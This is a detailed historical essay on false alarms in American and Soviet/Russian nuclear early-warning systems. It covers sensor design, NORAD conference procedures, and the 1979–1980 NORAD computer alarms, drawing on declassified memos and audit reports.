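# False alarms in automated nuclear early-warning systems

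## How a missile warning is produced and judged

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects long-range missiles in flight and reports them to a country's leaders within minutes. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs during the Cold War, Russia took over the Soviet one, and China is building its own. A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. It can result from faulty data, a sensor error or a misinterpretation of a correct detection. None of the best-known false alarms led to a nuclear launch. They occurred in 1979 and 1980 at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America; in 1983 in the Soviet satellite system; and in 1995 in Russia, where a Norwegian research rocket alarmed operators.

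Governments pay for these systems because bombers on a runway, missiles in silos and leaders in a capital are easy to destroy in a surprise attack. With a few minutes' notice, bomber crews can start their engines and leaders can board an aircraft. These protective measures help forces and leaders survive, and a commander can reverse them if the warning turns out to be wrong. A country can also use those minutes to fire its land-based missiles before the incoming warheads arrive, but it cannot reverse a launch. Both kinds of decision rest on the same early, incomplete evidence.

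### Sensors and warning times

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a good public description of the American system around 1980. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describe detection in two steps. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compares this signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars then track the missile itself and calculate where it will land. Radars cannot detect objects far beyond the horizon, so they pick up a distant missile only once it has climbed into view.

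Infrared sensors detect a missile's hot exhaust, while radar detects the missile itself, and a disturbance that imitates one will seldom imitate the other. In 1960, for example, a new radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after it picked up echoes from the moon, which would not have registered as rocket exhaust on an infrared sensor. Agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles is therefore independent confirmation. The military term for using such sensors together is dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater treat it as a basic feature of the warning system's design.

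An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer and arrive sooner. The warning time also depends on the sensor that detects the missile. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, gives figures for several systems. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radar stations in Alaska, Greenland and England, gave about 15 minutes of warning from the early 1960s. The infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program, which followed in the early 1970s, gave 25 to 30 minutes. The radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning for missiles launched from submarines off the North American coast.

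If a satellite reports an ICBM 25 to 30 minutes before impact and BMEWS can confirm it about 15 minutes before impact, waiting for the radar uses up 10 to 15 minutes, a third to a half of the whole flight. The wait is shorter for an SLBM, but very little time remains after it. Hart and Goldwater add that SLBMs could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, so the whole system might work for less time than the ICBMs behind them take to arrive. Commanders would then depend on whatever had survived, mostly aircraft that had taken off in time.

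### Four outcomes, and launch on warning

At any moment, an attack may or may not be under way and the system may or may not issue a warning, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | An attack is under way | No attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **The system warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **The system is silent** | Missed attack | Correct silence |

There is a tradeoff between missed launches and false alarms. Suppose a computer scores every infrared detection by how closely it resembles the exhaust of a known missile, and reports everything above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launches that look unusual, but also lets in more heat sources and reflections that are not missiles. Raising it keeps those out but risks missing a launch. Reducing both errors requires a better sensor or another kind of evidence. Hart and Goldwater call this balance "a continuing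 problem." The American practice was to keep the sensors sensitive and have people sort out the results, which largely explains the numbers given later.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what a government is prepared to do on a warning alone. Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the policy, found that in practice "launch under attack" required senior commanders to wait for confirmation. The alternatives are to strike first, on intelligence that the enemy is about to attack, or to absorb the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive.

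A 1975 RAND report in the same collection estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch. Since BMEWS leaves 15 minutes, a president who insists on radar confirmation has roughly eight minutes for everything else, including being located and briefed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was more confident in 1961, when he told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference, send the order and launch all the alert bombers and part of the missile force. At about the same time, planners on the National Security Council staff raised a different objection, that ballistic missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. Whether any country should plan to launch in this window remains in dispute.

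### From the sensor to the command posts

Around 1980, four American command posts received missile warnings. NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, decided whether North America was under attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center (NMCC), in the Pentagon, convened the emergency conferences and supported the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An alternate NMCC in Maryland was its backup.

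*Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the procedure as it stood in the mid-1980s. When a sensor site detected something, its computer checked the detection. For a missile, the radar computed a predicted point of impact. At the Pave Paws radars, which watched for SLBMs from the east and west coasts, the operator also reported how confident he or she was in the result. The launch data went automatically to Cheyenne Mountain, where the NORAD command director called the sensor sites. At the same time, the NMCC opened a conference with NORAD and SAC, and the director told the others whether the launch threatened North America. No significant action followed until a source other than the satellites had verified the detection. The only exception was for early and substantial evidence from a single source, and the article does not define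 "substantial".

Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and Pave Paws, the two sensors meant to detect an SLBM attack, sent their data directly to all four command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. A duty officer at SAC facing a possible SLBM attack could therefore compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, but for a BMEWS radar track he had only NORAD's version. NORAD also sent filler messages around the clock over the circuits that would carry a real warning, so the other posts could tell whether their lines were working.

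Comparing two displays was a useful test, but they could disagree even when nothing had broken. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of Congress's audit office, told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts processed data differently and could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

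Under this arrangement, the organization that judged whether an attack was under way did not command the forces that would respond. Hart and Goldwater asked a number of people whether one organization should do both. Nobody they questioned objected to the separation, because the two tasks involve different considerations and both would have to be done within a few minutes under extreme pressure. They also admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

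### The three conferences and how often they met

When the command posts had to judge an indication jointly, they held a formal telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater list three levels of conference and give the number held at each.

| Conference | Trigger | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | A detection that someone had to evaluate, or a change to a sensor that might produce odd data | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,850 from January 1979 through June 30, 1980 |
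| Threat Assessment Conference | The NORAD commander judged a threat to North America possible | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 in 1979 and 1980, up to the report of October 1980 |
| Missile Attack Conference | The threat persisted | All senior personnel, including the president | None, ever |

A Missile Display Conference ended once NORAD's commander in chief judged whether the data showed a threat. A Threat Assessment Conference was meant to determine the nature of the threat and direct the first protective measures. SAC's commander could send crews to their bombers on his own authority, without waiting for that conference. Hart and Goldwater thought he needed this power because the aircraft had so few minutes to escape.

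Of the 3,850 Missile Display Conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980, 3,703 were routine (1,544 in 1979 and 2,159 in 1980). The other 147, fewer than one in twenty-five, dealt with detections that might have threatened North America (78 in 1979 and 69 in 1980). On average, there were about seven conferences a day, including one about a possible threat every three or four days.

The routine conferences had two main causes. Infrared sensors respond to phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground that resemble a missile's heat, and a system with a low threshold reports many of them. Operators also called a conference when they moved or reconfigured a sensor, since the change might make it produce unusual data. Most of these conferences were therefore not strictly false alarms, because nobody had warned of an attack. The daily rate nearly tripled between 1979 and the first half of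 1980, but Hart and Goldwater give no reason for the increase, so it would be rash to treat either year as normal.

The routine figures also leave out false messages from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. Nobody had kept records of such failures before June 1980, so NORAD spokesmen could only guess that they happened two or three times a year.

White House papers also describe the middle level. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the alert list for these calls. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) described a seven-minute Threat Assessment call on June 21, 1978, as the third that year. He thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning because the report had come from a radar in North Dakota that would be among the last sensors to detect a real attack. NORAD traced the report to a computer mistake. In *SIOP Changes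 and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the lowest level of alert that reached him occurred two or three times a year. Hart and Goldwater's four conferences are roughly consistent with that rate.

The 1979 memo also shows that the procedure was less tidy in practice than in the Senate report. Odom had joined a call at four that morning about a single SLBM that a West Coast radar had reported. He wrote that under the rules, the NMCC duty officer should have gone on to a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have added Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered this but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also lists NUCFLASH as a separate type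 of call. Hart and Goldwater do not mention it, and they place the chairman in the Threat Assessment Conference, though Odom's memo implies that Jones was not in it that morning. The level of a conference is therefore only a rough measure of how seriously people took a warning. In June 1980, for example, an NMCC duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference to close an incident, so that everyone would know there was no attack.

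### The three checks

At the end of their report, Hart and Goldwater name three sources of uncertainty that the system would always have to deal with: physical phenomena that resemble a missile launch, misinterpretation of a real launch, and failures in computers and communications. Each gives the person judging a warning a question to check.

1. Does the display show what the sensors saw?
2. Did the sensors see a missile?
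3. Is the missile an attack?

Each of the four Threat Assessment Conferences that Hart and Goldwater list concerned one of these questions. In November 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's computers, and in June 1980 a faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages. In both cases the display did not show what the sensors had detected. In October 1979 (the night of Odom's call) a radar detected a real object, a rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected a Soviet SLBM launch. Soviet forces had fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the "fan" of one missile, the area in which it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

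To check whether NORAD's display matches what a sensor reported, an officer can compare it with the direct feed or telephone the sensor site. To check whether the sensor detected a real missile, the officer needs a sensor of another physical type, or at least another radar with a view of the same track. The usual order of detection also helps, because an ICBM attack that appears on the last radar in the sequence is hard to believe if it didn't first appear on the satellites or BMEWS.

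Independent confirmation helps much less with the third check, because a satellite and a radar will both detect a real rocket even if its flight is harmless. The number and direction of the missiles help tell a test from an attack, and the National Security Archive notes that Defense Support Program satellites could supply both. Beyond that, the officer has to rely on information from outside the warning system, such as advance notice of a launch or knowledge of the political situation.

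The order of the questions also matters. Someone who first asks why Moscow would fire two missiles is already assuming that the missiles exist, when a wrong digit in a message may have caused the warning.

### The Soviet and Russian chain

Far less is public about the Soviet system. It broadly resembles the American one, with satellites and radars that feed a central command post. *Early warning*, from the analyst Pavel Podvig's research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, describes how the satellite data travels. The satellites transmit in real time to a western control center at Serpukhov-15, in the Kaluga region near Moscow, and to an eastern one near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East. The centers process the data and pass the result to the system's command center at Solnechnogorsk, outside Moscow.

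The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System* reports that an alert at Serpukhov-15 includes the words "Launch. First echelon" and that a signal goes to the missile defense system at the same moment. It also quotes the Russian defense ministry describing the warning system as one of the first to detect possible missile attacks "in a fully automatic mode." Even with automatic detection, the duty officer at Serpukhov-15 in 1983 had to tell his superiors whether he believed the computer's warning.

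A warning goes from Solnechnogorsk to the General Staff, which would transmit any launch order, and to the country's leaders through the Cheget, a communications briefcase. An officer carries one near the president at all times, and the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one too. The briefcases connect all three to the nuclear command network, so the president can receive the warning, consult the other two and give the General Staff permission to use nuclear weapons.

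Sensor quality affects what can be concluded at each step of this chain. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that the system could probably detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. The absence of a warning was therefore good evidence against a large attack but poor evidence against a single missile.

It is harder to establish how Soviet leaders would have responded to a warning. The National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented. From the evidence that exists, it infers that top officials did not at first consider launch on warning possible, because they thought their warning systems were too weak to justify a quick launch. Blair has argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian planning as those systems improved.

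### The systems in 2026

The United States has kept the basic design of its warning system but replaced many of the parts. Space-Based Infrared System satellites have taken over most of the work of the Defense Support Program. Modernized radars still stand in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts and California, and NORAD still makes the assessment for North America. SAC closed in 1992, and US Strategic Command took over its nuclear role. The satellites are still vulnerable to attack. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, writes that the Soviet Union developed weapons against the small number of American early-warning satellites, and that Moscow still regards destroying US satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. If a satellite went silent in a crisis, American officers would therefore have to ask whether it had broken down or been attacked.

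China developed missile warning much later. It has placed infrared warning satellites in high orbit and built large ground radars, and Russia announced in 2019 that it was helping with the system. The US Defense Department believes that China is moving part of its nuclear force toward launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike." Much less is publicly known about how Chinese officers would evaluate a warning, and who would join the call, than Hart and Goldwater reported about the United States.

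Even specialists are uncertain about the state of Russia's early-warning satellites. The current system, called EKS or Kupol, combines Tundra satellites in high elliptical orbits with others in geosynchronous orbits (Hendrickx, *EKS*). *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system*, published by Podvig's Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, estimated in late December 2025 that only one Tundra might still be working, down from three that March. It based this on two of the satellites having stopped making the corrections that keep them in position.

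A few days later, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) softened the conclusion. The older Oko satellites had to hold their positions precisely because they looked for missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the Earth, so a Tundra that is drifting may still work. The project's overview page lists four satellites that may be operational as of January 2026. Four should be enough to cover all likely launch areas continuously, though reliable detection would probably require a full constellation of ten.

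Russia's radars are in better condition. The same overview lists working radars at eleven sites, ten in Russia and one in Belarus. Outsiders' information about them is still incomplete. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest Google Earth image of the new radar at Olenegorsk, in the far northwest, dates from 2021, and that the old one there may or may not still be running. If the more pessimistic estimate of the satellites is right, Russian officers have to rely mainly on radar. They would then lose roughly the first half of the warning time against ICBMs, and could no longer count on a second kind of sensor to confirm or contradict the radar data.

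## Does the display show what the sensors saw? The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The best-documented American false alarms started in NORAD's computers while the satellites and radars were working normally. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack that no sensor had detected. On June 3 and 6, 1980, screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed attacks that did not appear on NORAD's display. In each case, officers could tell that the alarm was false by comparing the display with the sensor data.

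### November 9, 1979, by the minute

The most detailed account by a senior official is a top-secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Odom (1979) forwarded it to Brzezinski twelve days after the alarm under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown timed events in minutes from the first alarm and gave no clock times.

The alarm began when a test scenario of a mass attack appeared on the live missile warning display in Cheyenne Mountain. As designed, NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The operators could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the alerting and verification steps for a mass raid. Meanwhile, the deputy director for operations at the National Military Command Center called a Threat Assessment Conference.

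Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the NMCC, who received some sensor data directly, had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. After about a minute, NORAD's own staff also began to find contradictions. The Defense Support Program satellites and their links were working but had detected none of the launches that appeared on NORAD's screen. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) on the screen. A 2020 National Security Archive posting gives a total of 1,400 missiles on the screens, which is compatible with Brown's figure, since that covers only SLBMs.

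The conference judged the warning spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. Its members saw no need for a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in Carter. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times: the test data flowed to the live side for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to state with confidence that no attack was under way. Both versions can be right if the officers on the call made up their minds a couple of minutes before NORAD issued its formal assessment. (A heading in the 2020 posting has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but the word "no" has evidently dropped out.)

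The sensors had detected nothing, but this was convincing evidence against an attack only because the officers also knew that the sensors and their links were working. If a satellite link had been down at that moment, the officers could have concluded very little from the lack of detections over that link.

### What took off

NORAD alerted its interceptors and launched ten fighters at once, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington without the president or the defense secretary. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon was revising the procedures for launching the fighters and the NEACP. Officials were still not entirely clear about the fighters later that month, when the State Department told NATO allies that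 they had taken off because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

Later accounts describe a much stronger military response. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, wrote that American bomber and missile forces "went on full alert." Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, described missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews on the way to their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose blog published Wright's article, says missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews had already boarded their planes.

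Brown's memo contradicts all of them. He told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force. Hart and Goldwater give the November alarm one line in their list of conferences, and they mention bomber crews starting their engines only when describing June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for a House committee, does mention on its cover that false messages had put the country's nuclear retaliatory forces on alert. But the audit covers the 1979 and 1980 alarms together, and SAC's response in June 1980 is enough to explain the remark.

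Brown wanted to reassure Carter about the warning system, so he had a reason to make the incident look small. But his memo was secret, Carter could easily have asked SAC what had happened, and Brown reported the embarrassing launches in the same memo. His wording could fit something short of an order, such as missile crews hearing that a warning had come in, but it is very hard to reconcile with a full nuclear alert. Later writers probably misdated the bomber crews' response, placing it in November 1979 instead of June 1980.

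### The "wrong tape" and the tests of March 1980

The November 1979 alarm occurred when a simulated Soviet attack somehow crossed into NORAD's regular warning display. NORAD was using the simulation software to test its 427M computers, which processed the warning data. The popular explanation is that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Newspapers published it within days, based on Pentagon briefings, and Wright still says a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape explanation a distortion.

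The simulated attack should not have reached NORAD's live displays. According to the U.S. Space Force, the plan was to test new attack warning software on an off-line backup system by simulating a world war with hundreds of artificial launch messages. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that tests had not reproduced the exact way a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. In the letter, which the National Security Archive has published, Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame.

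The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If a technician picked up the wrong tape, a rule about handling tapes may be enough. If simulated data crossed from an off-line machine to a live one by an unknown route, nobody can be sure that a rule has closed it, and the safe course is to test on computers with no connection to the live ones.

NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had recognized the problem with testing on the 427M before the alarm and had recommended an isolated test system, but the request had failed for lack of funds. They had a lot to test, as GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the 427M. Engineers were still building the system while officers used it to judge missile warnings. It should have reached its initial operating standard in 1976 and was still some months short of it in 1981.

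Brown nevertheless assured Carter in November that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated." He cited a new ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and a warning to everyone concerned.

Less than four months later, test data entered the live system as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains reports on both incidents. On March 5, a team was checking the new Pave Paws radar on the west coast, which was not yet in service, while a NORAD general observed. Two simulations ran correctly. In the next, the radar's computer classified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, which convened a Missile Display Conference about a minute after the simulation began.

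The organizers of the March 6 test, which used one of the missile-warning satellites, had notified all the command posts 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept everyone on an open telephone line. Even so, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. NORAD convened another Missile Display Conference within four minutes. The Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia. William Perry, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote on the same day that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had given the Australians the wrong instruction.

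No forces reacted to either event. On March 6 the advance notice worked, because everyone on the line knew at once that the data came from a test. But Brown had claimed that test data was kept out of the live system, and advance notice doesn't do that. It only prepares people to disbelieve the data. His ban had even less bearing on the March 5 error, which arose inside a radar's own computer and not from a connection at Cheyenne Mountain. Perry asked Gerald Dinneen, the assistant secretary responsible for command and control, to go to NORAD immediately and look for further repairs.

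### Zeros that became twos

The alarms of June 1980 came from the filler messages on NORAD's warning circuits. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. NORAD's main computer analyzed the sensor data, and a separate device, a communications multiplexer, formatted the results as messages and sent them out. One integrated circuit in the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A "000" could become "002" or "200," and the receiving command post would see two or 200 missiles reported.

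The fault changed random fields and affected random command posts. NORAD's own display received its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, so the officers at Cheyenne Mountain never saw the false numbers. They also could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

Brown listed what appeared on each display in a second report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

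| Date in 1980 | SAC | NMCC | Alternate NMCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | Nothing reported | 9,000 missiles, for a similarly short time |
| June 3 | 2 SLBMs, then 200; after six minutes, 2,020 ICBMs | After twelve minutes, 200 SLBMs; then 220 ICBMs | Nothing reported |
| June 6 | 2,000 ICBMs | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

The May 28 display vanished so quickly that the only response was an investigation by NORAD's engineers. On June 3, SAC's display showed two SLBMs at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and more eighteen seconds later. SAC called NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, the SAC duty controller had nonetheless sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines, a precaution SAC took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but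 stayed in the aircraft.

The numbers reappeared a few minutes later, first at SAC and then at the NMCC, where the duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference. The NMCC's screen then showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. The duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the crew of the NEACP, a command aircraft at Andrews, taxied into position for takeoff, but by then the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's screens and the senior watch officer kept the aircraft on the ground. The Pacific Command's airborne command post did take off and stayed in the air for several hours. Hart and Goldwater place its takeoff after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

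In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the responsible officers had recognized the indications as false within two or three minutes, so most of the half hour passed after they had reached that conclusion. The Air Force officers whom Hart and Goldwater interviewed gave three reasons for it: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the displays at the command posts differed.

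In November, only the first of these was fully available. The false attack was a carefully designed scenario that entered the system before NORAD distributed its warnings, so all the command posts received the same one. Their agreement was not evidence of a real attack, because they all depended on one source. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects several seemingly separate checks. In June, a telephone call to NORAD was good evidence because NORAD's display was right and the others were wrong. But in the first minute of the November alarm, a caller would have reached people who had the false attack on their own screen. Direct data from the sensors exposed the error on both occasions.

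SAC did not have all of that data, however. On June 3, its second false display showed 2,020 ICBMs supposedly tracked by BMEWS, a radar system that sent its data only to NORAD. SAC's officers could see that the satellites had reported no launches, but they had to ask NORAD what the radar had detected.

NORAD then kept its computers in their June 3 configuration, hoping the fault would recur so that engineers could isolate it. It did so at 3:38 p.m. on June 6. Programmers had by then installed an automatic interrupt to catch false data, but it did not stop the error from going out. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although the command posts now had a permanently open voice line. A Missile Display Conference met two minutes after the first display, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data. SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

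GAO lists the June 6 incident among the Threat Assessment Conferences, apparently by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, reports that the officers kept the incident below that level and that the NEACP did not move. Hart and Goldwater leave it out of their list. Afterward NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

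### The chip and the missing error check

The suspected circuit cost 46 cents, and the price made the story famous. The evidence that it caused the June alarms was good but incomplete. Ford Aerospace, one of NORAD's contractors, concluded that the chip was responsible, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. In July, however, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Random 2s also don't explain the 9,000 missiles on May 28 or the 6 on June 6. Either the circuit sometimes produced other errors or the published description is too simple.

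Occasional component failures are normal in a large computer system, and designers have standard ways to keep the resulting errors from reaching anybody. In ordinary binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. A parity check catches this error. The sender adds a bit that makes the number of 1s even, and the receiver rejects any message with an odd number of 1s. Parity misses an error in two bits, such as one that turns a 0 into a 6 (0110). A cyclic redundancy check is stronger. The sender performs a kind of long division on the whole message and attaches the remainder, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Almost any corruption will change the remainder.

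The position of the check matters as much as its type. If the multiplexer fills in the wrong numbers and then calculates the remainder from them, the false message will pass the check. The calculation has to come before the component that might fail, and the comparison has to come after it. Engineers added parity and cyclic redundancy checks to the 427M after the June alarms, and NORAD added programs that followed each message through its preparation to make sure the output matched the input.

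GAO concluded in 1981 that the false alarms resulted from errors in operating procedure and insufficient software checks on outgoing warning messages. This explains the alarms better than the failed chip alone, because any other fault in the same part of the system could have produced the same kind of message.

### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call

Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, repeats in his memoir what Brzezinski told him about one of these alarms. By this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and reported that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski told him to call back with confirmation and to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. When Odom called again, he said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He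 was one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems were not reporting any launches.

Gates blames the false alarm on military exercise tapes, which would date the telephone call to November 9, 1979, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. But the call came at 3 a.m., and the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time. UPI (2019) reports that analysts were looking at the false attack at 3 a.m., but it seems to have given the time of the call as the time of the alarm.

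June 3, 1980, fits better than the November date. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, while participants in the November conference had their answer in less than six minutes. SAC's bomber crews started their engines in June but not in November. A circuit writing 2s among zeros could also produce the figure 2,200, but not 250, and neither figure is in Brown's list for that night.

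The National Security Archive doubts Gates's account in its 2020 posting, which includes Odom's comment on the June 3 conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie." The comment shows that Odom was on the line, but not that he woke Brzezinski. Kimball updated his essay after the documents came out and now dates the call to June 3, but he still attributes the alarm to simulation software, which caused the November alarm. Another possible date is October 3, 1979, the night of a call in which, according to the Archive, Odom wondered how to use the last four or five minutes before impact.

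Brzezinski may well have received a call like the one in Gates's memoir, most likely on June 3. But Gates was retelling Brzezinski's recollection, and the details seem to come from more than one alarm. If no such call took place in November, the *New York Times*'s sources were probably right when they told the paper that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. Leonid Brezhnev had read such reports when he protested to Carter a few days later.

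### The repairs and their limits

The largest repair was the separate test computer that NORAD had failed to get before November 1979, which GAO said cost $16 million. It was functionally equivalent to the 427M but stood outside Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado Springs, and had no electrical connection to the live system, so engineers could develop and test software there without risk to the live displays. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the facility began limited work on September 29, 1980. It guarded against a repeat of the November alarm even though nobody had found how the test data had reached the live system.

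Most of the repairs for the June fault were changes to messages and displays. NORAD began checking its lines with standard communications test messages instead of blank attack warnings, so a corrupted line check would no longer look like a warning. Officers at Cheyenne Mountain got a display of what their computers were transmitting and an alarm that sounded when a real warning message went out. The commander in chief also had to release every outgoing warning. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version first.

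In 1985 Bowsher estimated the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facility at over $16 million. GAO had given nearly the same figure for the facility alone, so the June repairs must have cost very little by comparison.

Senators Hart and Goldwater blamed the deeper problem on the federal rules for buying computers, which held NORAD to the same procedures as an office buying machines for a payroll, and they wanted NORAD exempted. GAO, however, found no link between those rules and either the false alarms or the delays. Buying the 427M had taken the normal 34 months, but getting it to work was expected to bring the total to 155 months, compared with 64 for a typical system. GAO attributed the delay to dividing the work among eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, and to the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs requiring NORAD to use standard military computers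 that were not designed for processing data in real time. The comparison of schedules is strong evidence that the purchasing rules did not cause the delays. GAO's evidence on the false alarms is weaker, because it relied mainly on finding no document that connected them to the rules.

GAO expected in 1981 that an alarm like the one in November 1979 would not recur, and no later case of that kind is publicly known. But Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped" and that NORAD was still working on the problem. He did not describe these events, so their causes may have differed from that of the 1979 alarm. Bruce Blair also found that warning-system failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alert measures.

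By then NORAD had installed backup systems that could bypass the 427M entirely, and it had nearly finished an uninterruptible power supply. Without that supply, a power cut could leave the computers down for five or six minutes. The software was still hard to change because the 427M did not keep its functions separate. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs had lifted the requirement to use the standard computers, but NORAD was still using them in 1985. The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987 but now did not expect them before 1992.

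## Did the sensor see a missile? The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

In the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars had detected nothing, so officers could find the error by checking the sensor data. This check does not help when a sensor detects something real, such as an echo or a flash of light, and a computer classifies it as a missile. The best-known alarm of this kind occurred on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American launches. Radars in Greenland and Oregon had produced simpler false alarms of this kind years earlier.

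### Echoes from the moon and a track off Oregon

In October 1960, the Greenland radar reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack. The National Security Archive writes that people quickly understood the report was false. The radar itself had worked, and the echoes were real. A radar measures distance by timing each echo. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. The computer probably matched the late echoes to recent pulses and so placed the moon a few thousand kilometers away instead of nearly 400,000.

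The radar that prompted Odom's four o'clock call on October 3, 1979, was at Mount Hebo, Oregon. It was one of three on the West Coast, and it indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched ballistic missile would come down 150 nautical miles offshore. No second radar confirmed the track, so the duty officer at the Pentagon held back the higher-level call.

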